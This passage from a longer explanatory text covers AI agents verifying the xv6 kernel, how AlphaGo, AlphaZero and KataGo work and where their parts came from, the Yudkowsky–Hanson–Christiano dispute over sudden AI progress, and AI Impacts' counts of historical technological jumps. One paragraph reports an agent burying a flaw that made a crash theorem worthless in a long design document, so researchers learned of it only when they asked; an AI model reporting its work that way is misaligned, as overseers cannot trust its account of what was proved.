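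The agents struggled to find the right abstractions. When they worked on the file system, they wrote every specification in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the proofs became too complicated to finish. Once the researchers made them describe files and directories instead, they could complete the work. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal. The researchers usually had to discard its work and start again with a more precise goal, and in three cases they needed three attempts. Altogether, the researchers typed about 160,000 words of instructions.

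This division of labour suggests that the agents are very good at joining existing components once someone has chosen them and defined how they should fit, even when the work takes more than a million lines of code. Choosing the components well still depended on two people who know operating systems extremely well.

Proof repairs that would once have taken a specialist weeks have also become routine with AI. The researchers updated the proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. In most cases, code had only moved in memory. An update for a version that added a check to the code took about 12 hours, and changes to existing specifications remained the slowest part of the work.

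### Whether anyone can verify large systems this way

Heiser wrote his essay before the xv6 proof appeared. He did not expect anyone to verify a system really comparable to seL4 at much lower cost any time soon, and he was even more doubtful about fully automatic provers, which look for a proof without human guidance. The xv6 proof is strong evidence against the first prediction, although Heiser could fairly say that xv6, a teaching system, is not the same kind of kernel. It doesn't test the second, because the agents used an interactive prover, with the AI replacing the human expert. Donaldson also doubts that AI will fundamentally change the automatic methods. Many of them have to consider every state a program could be in, and a language model can't reduce that number.

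Linux has about 40 million lines of code, some 6,000 times as many as xv6. If the cost of AI subscriptions grew in proportion to the code, verifying all of Linux would cost roughly $18 million. If it grew with the square of the code's size, as Heiser's rule suggests when specifications grow in step with code, it would cost roughly $100 billion or more. The actual cost would depend on how far people could divide Linux into parts with simple, stable boundaries, which is the kind of design the agents were worst at.

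*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. People still need to know what has been proved, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of a useless statement. At one stage, the xv6 theorem about surviving a crash assumed that the disk returned to its original contents after every restart, which made the theorem worthless. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers found out only when they asked whether the work was complete.

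People have to understand the final statement, but they can skip the 1.3 million lines that the agents wrote. For the "hello world" theorem, the statement depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions, nearly as long as xv6 itself, plus a 21,000-line model of the processor. Such models can also be wrong. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared theirs with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, they found 35 discrepancies. In one, the model carried out disk requests strictly in order, while the emulator sometimes rearranged them.

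A proof may also cover only part of what people use. According to seL4 (2025), the kernel ran on 29 hardware platforms when one recent project began, but its proofs held for only 5 of them. In a keynote abstract published by seL4 (2026), Anjana Rajan objects more broadly that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". A system can be unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved.

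The helicopter's engineers did less work than verifying everything would have taken. They relied on a proof for the small part that kept the others apart, and designed the system so that a failure elsewhere couldn't spread. This works when safety depends mainly on separation, but it wouldn't show that a bank's software calculates interest correctly. For that, someone would have to specify the calculation and verify the code that performs it. AI has made verifying the code much less work than specifying the calculation.

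## What was new and what was borrowed in AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. It learned partly from games between people. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. AlphaZero followed that December and learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in the same way. Almost every part of these programs had precedents in earlier work, but they played far better than any Go program before them, so people on both sides of the argument about AI progress cite them.

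### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero uses a single neural network. Given a board position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and a score, *v*, that predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its parameters start out random, so its early outputs are useless.

Before each move, the program searches ahead by running simulations, 800 of them per move during training. A simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

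*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the average score of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, *P* is the network's probability for the move, *n* is the number of simulations that have tried it, *N* is the sum of *n* over all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network scores it and the program updates the average for each move along the path.

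Suppose *c* is 1 and the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. After 99 simulations, the program has tried A 90 times with an average score of 0.1, and B nine times with an average of 0.3. A's total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 9.95/91 = 0.17, and B's is 0.3 + 0.1 × 9.95/10 = 0.40, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps scoring well, it will eventually get most of the simulations, even though the network gave A a higher probability.

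The program chooses moves in proportion to how many simulations tried them, and plays both sides until the game ends. Every position then becomes a training example with two targets: the share of simulations that each move received, π, and the actual result, *z*. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

where *p* is the network's probability for each move, plus a small penalty on large parameters. This brings the predicted score closer to the real result and the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices. A better network makes the next search stronger, the stronger search supplies better targets, and the cycle repeats. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained the chess version this way for nine hours, on 44 million games.

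### Where the parts came from

DeepMind's papers acknowledge earlier uses of most of the parts.

| Part of AlphaGo or its successors | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Learning from self-play | Draughts, 1959; backgammon, 1994 |
| Policy iteration: repeatedly evaluating a way of acting and improving it | Decision theory, 1960 |
| Convolutional networks, which look for the same patterns all over a grid | Pattern recognition, 1980 |
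| Monte Carlo tree search, which explores moves through simulated games | Go, 2006 |
| Guiding that search with a probability for each move | 2011 |
| Training a network to copy the moves a search chooses | Atari games, 2014 |
| Networks that predict experts' Go moves | 2014 |
| Residual networks, whose shortcut connections make very deep networks easier to train | Image recognition, 2015 |
| Tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks | Google's data centres, 2015 |

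A timeline from the University of Alberta credits the move-predicting networks to DeepMind and, independently, to a team in Edinburgh.

The main new step in AlphaGo Zero was to run the search repeatedly inside the training loop. The Atari program of 2014 had trained a network to copy a fixed search, but the search never used that network, so it could not improve. The AlphaZero paper cites a 2017 program for the board game Hex that used a very similar loop. As with BitTorrent and its rivals, this suggests that the components were ready and that more than one team could see how to combine them.

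DeepMind was also the first to reach superhuman strength at Go without training on human games. In *A big step for AI*, a commentary published with the AlphaGo Zero paper, Satinder Singh noted that AlphaGo had built on earlier work but still considered AlphaGo Zero a very large advance. Both judgements can be right, because the first is about the components and the second is about the result.

### What the parts contributed

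The first AlphaGo was more complicated than AlphaZero. Its policy network, which proposed moves, learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong players on a Go server. A separate value network learned from self-play games to predict the winner. To score a position, the search averaged the value network's prediction with the result of a rollout, in which the program quickly played the game to the end using a much simpler way of choosing moves.

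*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports Elo ratings for versions of AlphaGo with and without each network. These ratings allow a four-way comparison that an ordinary ablation leaves out. All four versions below used rollouts. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games.

| | No value network | Value network |
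|---|---|---|
| **No policy network** | 1,457 | 2,077 |
| **Policy network** | 2,416 | 2,890 |

The value network alone added 620 Elo points and the policy network alone added 959. Together they added 1,433, slightly less than the sum of 1,579. Each network was therefore very useful without the other, which counts against the idea that AlphaGo leapt ahead because its parts were worthless separately. The comparison depends on the scale, however, because adding Elo points multiplies the odds of winning. The value network multiplied the odds by about 35, the policy network by 250, and the two together by 3,800, which is far more than the sum of their separate effects. Elo is the better scale here because people had used it to measure earlier progress.

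Without either network, AlphaGo would have been much weaker than Crazy Stone, the best existing program in the tournament, which had a rating of 1,929. DeepMind's lead therefore didn't come from starting with a better conventional Go program.

AlphaGo Zero merged AlphaGo's policy and value networks into one and dropped the rollouts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that switching to a residual network improved AlphaGo by more than 600 Elo points, and that merging the networks added about another 600. DeepMind had borrowed residual networks from image recognition, so the first of these large gains came from applying an existing component to Go. Search made an even larger difference, raising the AlphaGo Zero network's rating from 3,055, when it played its most probable move, to 5,185.

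AlphaGo Master helps separate the effect of the new method from the effect of removing human knowledge. It used AlphaGo Zero's network design and training method, but its training began with human games and it kept some handcrafted features. Master had a rating of 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. So a program that used human knowledge had already made most of the gain of about 1,450 points between that version and AlphaGo Zero. Dropping that knowledge accounted for at most about 330 points.

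### KataGo's many small savings

AlphaZero's simple design required a lot of computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that AlphaZero's main Go run used 41 TPU-years. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), Facebook's open reimplementation, took about 74 GPU-years (a GPU is a graphics processor). Wu's program, KataGo, overtook Facebook's after about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly one-fiftieth as much computation.

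Wu removed one group of improvements at a time and measured how much longer training then took to reach the same strength.

| Improvement | Slowdown without it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point on the board | 1.65 times | Similar to a 2018 Go program |
| Letting distant parts of the board affect each other in the network | 1.60 times | Similar to 2018 work on image recognition |
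| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times | Mostly from earlier Go programs |
| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37 times | New |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times | A 2016 Go program |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the bad ones from the training targets | 1.25 times | New |

The ownership predictions help because a win or a loss provides very little information about a long game. If the program lost because it misjudged one corner, the ownership target identifies that corner. KataGo also mixed deep and quick searches because the network needs many finished games to learn to predict winners, but it learns good moves from deep searches, which slow the games down. KataGo therefore searched deeply on only about a quarter of turns and played the others quickly.

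The six factors multiply to about 9.1. Wu thinks this is too low because several improvements were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. Wu also attributes some of the remaining reduction in compute to better engineering. The two new techniques account for a factor of 1.7, and the four borrowed or adapted ones for 5.3. On a logarithmic scale, no single technique accounts for more than about a quarter of the measured gain. This is close to Hanson's picture of many modest improvements, although these came after AlphaZero's large improvement and reduced the compute it required.

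Some of these savings may not carry over to other problems. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that the best way to divide computing power between finishing more games and searching more positions depends on which game is being learned. People also used the savings to train stronger networks. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later KataGo networks took more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, about 29 times the 513 in Wu's original run.

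### From Go to chess

DeepMind needed few changes to apply AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi. AlphaZero allowed for draws, stopped relying on the symmetry of the Go board, and used almost the same settings in all three games, with a separately trained network for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. This is one of the stronger pieces of evidence for Yudkowsky's position, since conventional chess and Go programs contained a great deal of game-specific knowledge.

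After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, and this hardware is so different that the fairness of the match is hard to judge.

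Chess is stronger evidence than Go that a combination can matter more than its parts. For decades, the best chess programs had used alpha-beta search, which skips a line of play once it has proved that a player has a better alternative. Programs that used Monte Carlo tree search instead were much weaker. Programs that kept alpha-beta but added a neural network were too slow to compete with those that used handcrafted scoring rules. AlphaZero made both changes and beat Stockfish, a leading alpha-beta program. Silver and colleagues suggest that a network's errors tend to cancel out when Monte Carlo tree search averages many positions, whereas alpha-beta search can carry the largest error through to the choice of move.

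Stockfish later succeeded with a different combination. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network of a kind that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi two years earlier. Each move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so an ordinary processor can update the network's calculations quickly. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search and became roughly 100 Elo points stronger. This supports Hanson's view that engineers can add a new tool to a complex system without replacing everything else. But in 2023 the developers entirely removed the handcrafted scoring rules and the chess knowledge accumulated in them, as Yudkowsky might have expected.

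### The dispute of 2017

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of his debate with Hanson. People had built up Go knowledge over centuries and taught it to children from an early age, but AlphaGo Zero played better without using any of it. Yudkowsky had understood Hanson to think that such accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains across many fields.

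He also argued that DeepMind hadn't needed a market of specialised companies to supply its components. If nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, he thought, the reason was that Google had special chips or that DeepMind was unusually good at using existing ideas such as residual networks. He added that Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far beyond human ability in about two years, without any AI improving its own design.

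Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs. He answered that people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn the game. He thought that if Hanson's side now wanted to assume the real world is much harder to learn from, they should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. He accepted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI.

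Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more in a long list of simple, general tools. He was asking whether one small system could outperform the rest of the world across tasks as broad as the whole economy. He thought AI had progressed slowly when averaged over all those tasks, and he had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates. He argued that one capable system that mostly used one simple tool couldn't show that general ability would need only a few such tools.

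One reader answered that Hanson was treating the result as almost no evidence. The reader argued that programmers had previously used complicated combinations of parts to capture a game's structure, and that a simpler design had now replaced much of that complexity and worked better. Hanson said he was treating it as the difference between having *N* simple tools and *N* + 1. Another reader regarded AlphaGo Zero as the third or fourth result of its kind, after neural networks' successes in image recognition and Atari games. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3. If simple designs kept replacing specialised ones, Hanson's list of separate tools would become less convincing.

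Yudkowsky was right that human Go knowledge was unnecessary, although Master's rating shows that the new design had produced most of the gain while still using that knowledge. Some built-in Go knowledge still reduced the computation KataGo needed to learn. For example, its inputs identify ladders, long sequences of forced captures that human beginners learn early but AlphaGo Zero discovered surprisingly late in training.

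Yudkowsky's account also understates how much computing power the program needed. He listed its four TPUs among its striking features, but those were the chips it used to play matches. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game takes around 200 moves, one machine would have needed more than 12 years to play them, so DeepMind must have used well over a thousand machines.

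DeepMind built its program without buying parts from other AI companies, but most of the ideas came from other people's published research. This is close to what Hanson meant when he said that teams benefit from one another's innovations. DeepMind's lead in Go was also short. Facebook and a volunteer project called Leela Zero both reproduced the method within about two years, and Wu then trained a stronger program than Facebook's on fewer than 30 GPUs. This is only weak evidence about how long a secretive project could keep its lead, because DeepMind had published its design.

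### How far Go programs jumped

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo again in September 2021, focusing on how far ahead of the trend it had been. Christiano said Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. A stone is a unit of handicap, worth about 230 Elo points by DeepMind's conversion. He put the earlier rate at roughly 200 Elo points a year. The table compares the AlphaGo versions with a line that starts from Crazy Stone's rating in October 2015 and rises at that rate.

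| Date | Program | Rating | Earlier trend | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo, Fan Hui match | 3,144 | 1,929 | 6 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, Lee Sedol match | 3,739 | 2,010 | 9 |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 2,180 | 13 |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 2,330 | 14 |

The jump came in several large steps, and DeepMind's researchers would have seen smaller ones in between. Christiano first guessed that the final lead was about five years. He then recalculated it in Elo and found that the best version was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in five, or a lead of 11 years. He subtracted at least two years for the more powerful hardware the program used in play, and noted that ratings based on games between similar programs exaggerate the differences at the top. He settled on about ten years, which is AI Impacts'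 threshold for a moderate discontinuity. The table shows a larger lead because Crazy Stone in 2015 had about the rating that his calculation implies for 2012.

Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in stones because he suspected that somebody might have searched for a measure that made the past look predictable. He said that going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years was a huge leap. Christiano replied that he used a stone only as a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of past progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted this. Christiano moved his estimate a long way toward Yudkowsky's view. He said that if AI's ability to improve AI rose as AlphaZero's playing strength had, it would happen extremely fast, but he didn't expect this.

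Hardware explains some of the first jump. The version that played Fan Hui used 176 GPUs and was about 250 rating points stronger than the single-machine version, which used eight. In a separate test with less thinking time, AlphaGo was rated 2,181 with one GPU, only about a year ahead of Crazy Stone, and 2,738 with two, about four years ahead. AlphaGo could therefore keep much of its lead on a single machine with two GPUs and 48 CPUs, compared with Crazy Stone's 32 CPUs.

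The later jumps are harder to explain by the hardware used in play. AlphaGo Zero needed four TPUs, while the version that beat Lee Sedol needed 48. DeepMind (2017) credits the falling power consumption of successive versions first to better hardware and then to better algorithms. Hardware still mattered for training. *ELF OpenGo* also found that doubling the amount of search added about 200 points to a fully trained program, as much as a year of earlier progress.

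Money probably explains more of the jump in Go. Christiano said earlier Go programmers had made very little investment, and that even AlphaGo's prototype took much more engineering than any previous attempt. Far more people had worked on chess, where AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish. That corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, or roughly two years of progress at the 50 points a year that chess programs had averaged. Frequent draws compress chess ratings, so this probably understates AlphaZero's advantage, but the same method still produced a much smaller jump in chess than in Go, as Christiano's argument from competition predicts. Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind had been trying to play chess with simpler, more general code, not to get the highest possible rating.

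### EfficientZero

The same line of research led to EfficientZero, the Atari program that Yudkowsky offered as a counterexample in November 2021. It built directly on DeepMind's MuZero, which kept AlphaZero's search but learned to predict the results of its actions instead of being given the rules. MuZero's predictions improved only through feedback on rewards, scores and choices of action, which provided very little information per frame. EfficientZero also compared its internal description of the predicted next frame with its description of the real one. Each description contains at least a few hundred numbers, so the program learned much more from each frame.

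Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, called this a "super obvious thing to do" and wondered why DeepMind hadn't already done it, since people had discussed it around 2018. Shah, who worked at DeepMind, speculated that the change might make the program worse at board games, and that DeepMind wanted one algorithm for everything. If so, a team that cared only about Atari could have made an easy improvement. That supports Christiano's point about neglected problems, but it also shows that a leading laboratory can leave a useful combination for others to find.

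Christiano guessed that the amount of play needed to reach a given score had fallen about fourfold two years earlier and twofold the year after, which would make another fourfold fall fast but not a break with the past. Yudkowsky answered that if a two-year gap in effort was enough for a big jump, the research that finally leads to general AI could have a similar gap. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked Christiano about a further reply he expected from Yudkowsky, that DeepMind saw both Atari and learning from little data as important steps towards general AI, so its neglect of the problem would count against the claim that direct work on general AI makes progress smooth. Christiano answered that learning Atari games from two hours of play was not a very interesting test, and that DeepMind might well agree.

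They also disagreed about how much one surprise can prove. Christiano said he would give many such events a probability of around 10%, so he expected some of them to happen. To score better than Christiano when they did, Yudkowsky would have to give them higher probabilities, and he would then score worse whenever progress was ordinary. If Yudkowsky expected a jump on 20% of benchmarks and Christiano on 10%, one jump would favour Yudkowsky's view by two to one. Each benchmark without a jump would favour Christiano's by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125 to one, so six of them would cancel out the jump (1.125⁶ ≈ 2). Christiano offered to predict results on future benchmarks, so that the uneventful ones would count as well.

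## How often technologies and algorithms have jumped

People remember famous leaps better than uneventful decades, so it is hard to tell from examples how often leaps happen. AI Impacts tried to count them by gathering suspected cases from its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, then looking for measures with enough data to show a trend. It ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. Ten events put at least one of these measures more than a century ahead of a clear earlier trend.

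| Date | Event | Measure | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
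| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Only two of the ten clearly depended on a newly discovered natural phenomenon, one on nuclear fission and the other on superconductivity in ceramics. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and the next year they found another that did so above 90 kelvin (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

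Several of the other jumps happened because somebody wanted something extreme. Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, although the gun was inaccurate and its barrel wore out quickly. Grace suggests such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

An unpowered object must start at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while aircraft were crossing at a few hundred. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Someone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump, as with aeroplanes in 1919.

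Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Progress was smoother in measures close to the main purpose of an activity. This fits Christiano's argument that competition removes easy gains, since people presumably work hardest on what they care about most. However, the researchers did not measure how much work went into improving what each trend tracked.

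A jump was also often the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect progress to stay faster than before.

### What the totals mean

The totals differ because one event can affect several measures. The 1919 flight, for example, set records for both passengers and military payloads. The table lists each event under the measure where its jump was clearest.

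| | Events | Jumps in individual trends |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trend, over 100 years | 10 | 14 |
| Clear trend, 10 to 100 years | 5 | 6 |
| Unclear trend | 48 | 68 |
| Total | 63 | 88 |

Grace gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of her article and 38 at the end. The full results use 38. Of these, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and 20 (53%) had a jump of some kind.

These percentages are too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends they suspected had jumped. Suppose there were 1,000 trends in the world and 50 had a large jump. Researchers who picked the 38 most suspicious trends might find jumps in 12 of them, a rate of 32%, although the true rate was 5%. AI Impacts therefore describes its result as a "loose upper bound". Other errors lower the percentages. For example, the researchers covered only part of the history of some trends,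 and may have missed jumps outside that period.

Even in this sample, most progress did not come from large jumps. Large, robust jumps accounted for an average of 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. In trends with at least one such jump, they accounted for 38%.

### Nuclear weapons

*The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) estimates that the first nuclear weapons were equivalent to about 6,000 years of progress in explosives at the earlier rate. AI Impacts compares explosives by the amount of TNT needed to match the power of a given weight of each. By this measure, the power of explosives had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, and then it doubled more than eleven times at once. If each doubling had taken 550 years, eleven would have taken 6,050 years.

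AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the bomb about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. This figure is very sensitive to the slow growth before 1945. If the 1,100 years had brought 1.75 doublings instead of two, each would have taken about 630 years, and eleven would take about 6,900. Drawing the earlier trend as a straight line, or leaving out early gunpowder, still puts the bomb more than 3,000 years ahead, so no reasonable reading of that trend would have predicted it.

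The evidence on cost consists of a few prices. In 2014 dollars, an extra nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and enough ammonium nitrate to match it cost $5,600. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough because the older prices cover only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb.

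Nuclear weapons quickly became cheaper and more powerful after the first bombs. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that the wartime bombs, including the whole Manhattan Project, cost about as much per person killed as firebombing did, and that nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper by 1950. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the best explosive at 4,500 times the power of TNT in 1945 and 5 million times in 1960, another ten doublings in 15 years and almost as many as in the original jump.

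Grace also distinguishes this jump from the sudden start of a reactor, which Yudkowsky uses as an analogy for AI. The bomb was so powerful for its weight because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. A fuel that released nuclear energy slowly would also have been thousands of years of progress ahead of coal.

### The *Great Eastern*

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts the ship 416 years ahead of trend by tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead by weight. The researchers had no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so they based the trend on the Royal Navy's largest ships. This seems reasonable, because the *Persia*, the world's largest ship three years before the *Great Eastern*, was only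 slightly bigger than the navy's largest. The *Great Eastern* had nearly six times the *Persia*'s tonnage.

The *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, but no ship, however large, could have been further ahead, because that curve reached infinity in about 1869. Real ships soon stopped following the curve, and nobody built a ship longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899. By that comparison, it was about 40 years early, which is still a substantial jump but far less than 400 years.

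The ship had an iron hull, which avoided the size limit that wood had imposed until recently. AI Impacts attributes the jump to a combination of innovation and poor financial decisions. The company had expected $700,000 from the ship's first American venture and took in $120,000. The holds were never full, and after years of losses the owners sold the ship to a company that used it to lay cables, including the telegraph cable of 1866. A builder can thus get far ahead of a trend by spending more than other builders think sensible on methods they also have, so such a jump doesn't show that the builder has a lasting advantage.

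### A broader sample of technologies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which nobody had drawn up with jumps in mind. He judged each one, mostly by reading its article, and concluded that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the list). They were in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, cars, transistors and PCR (a method of copying DNA).

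Sempere guessed that about a third of the 12 would be large and robust if studied as closely as AI Impacts had studied its trends. That would be 4 out of 50, or 8%. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the technologies on his list and found jumps in three, all large and robust. This agrees with his guess, but eight cases is a very small sample. He also thought that the robustness test excludes some real jumps that are poorly documented, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

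He then estimated how long technologies take to jump, leaving out printing and counting from either 1750 or the beginning of the technology. The average time to a big jump was 88 years, which implies a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that ever has one. If only about one technology in ten ever has a large, robust jump, the chance for an arbitrary technology is about 0.1% a year. AI Impacts found the same average rate in its trends. But the 88-year average includes only technologies that have already jumped, and the chance of a jump may vary over a technology's life.

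The survey avoids the worst of the selection problem but relies much more on one person's judgement. Sempere warned that his interest in jumps might make him see too many. A commenter added that some of his categories are very broad. Robotics, for example, contains many separate technologies, and a jump in one could make the whole category count. Sempere checked this by dividing the list into broad and narrow categories and found big jumps in about 24% of each.

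Another reader thought the question was close to useless, because with enough archives, hindsight and possible measures, somebody can make almost any development look continuous. Coronavirus cases, for example, followed a smooth curve. The reader suggested asking instead whether an advance came suddenly for other large groups that had to make decisions about it, and asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous for the Aztecs.

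Sempere answered that he had not explained jumps away like this. Radar went through several gradually improving versions in the Second World War, but he still counted it because it improved quickly enough to make German submarines much less effective. His answer defends the survey but does not refute the reader's main point. Spanish ships surprised the Aztecs because the Aztecs had seen none of the earlier ones, and a study of European shipbuilding would not reveal that. Such surprises must be more common than jumps in a specialist's records, and neither AI Impacts nor Sempere set out to count them.

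### Poor first versions

The first version of most new technologies is bad, which gives people some warning. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) gives several examples from research at AI Impacts. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing. The first equipment for purifying penicillin made too little to save the first patient, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication.

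Korzekwa thinks this happens because the easiest way to reach a milestone is to ignore everything else. To get a wartime bomber across the ocean, its builders could give up its ability to carry bombs in exchange for range. Many easy improvements remain afterwards, so progress speeds up. Between 1800 and 1945, the brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years.

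The atomic bomb is his clearest exception. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly and secretly from extremely scarce materials, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He thinks that without that pressure they would probably have built at least one device that was useless as a weapon.

A commenter objected that a bomb physically required a large amount of fissile material and that even an inefficient one was far more powerful than any conventional bomb. Korzekwa argued that the useless version would have been too heavy to fly, not too weak. Both explanations could be right, and both suggest that a first version is likely to be powerful when each attempt is very expensive.

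Korzekwa did not test these patterns statistically. Most of his examples are technologies that people already suspected had jumped, and he thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong. Computer chips are an obvious counterexample to the idea that new methods speed up progress, because they improved smoothly through major changes in their design.

### Whole programs

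The earlier *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) looked at software progress in logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems such as staff scheduling, and machine learning. Better algorithms generally contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, and progress was fairly smooth from year to year.

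Programs that solve satisfiability problems have improved much more smoothly on average than on individual problems. A satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In competitions held between 2007 and 2011, problems that appeared in more than one competition took an average of 35% less time to solve after two years. But the reduction ranged from almost none to nearly 100%, and a few problems took longer than before. In a separate set of records, programs failed to solve one problem within 3,000 seconds in 1994 but solved it in a hundredth of a second in 1996. The researcher who compiled those records chose problems that illustrated fast progress.

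Machine learning had one famous leap, which came in 2012 at the ImageNet competition, where programs label photographs. Geoffrey Hinton's team got about 15% wrong, while everyone else got about 25% wrong. The result stunned researchers in the field, but it came mostly from existing components. Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks, said in an email quoted by Grace that the team had used his old method with a few tricks. He credited a very efficient program for graphics processors, a large dataset and eight months of trying things out. AI Impacts later found that the result was less than ten years ahead of trend, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity, although that trend was only two years long.

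Grace warns that her data probably make progress look too fast, because people tend to write about algorithms that have improved a lot and often choose their examples after the results are known. She trusts competitions more because their organisers pick the problems in advance.

### Single algorithms

Progress looks far less smooth within individual families of algorithms. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families, each solving one problem exactly. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. By this standard, families averaged 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm.

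Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because the number of steps had grown exponentially with problem size and someone found a method where it grew much more slowly. For the rest, the improvement depended heavily on problem size.

| Items in the problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
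|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

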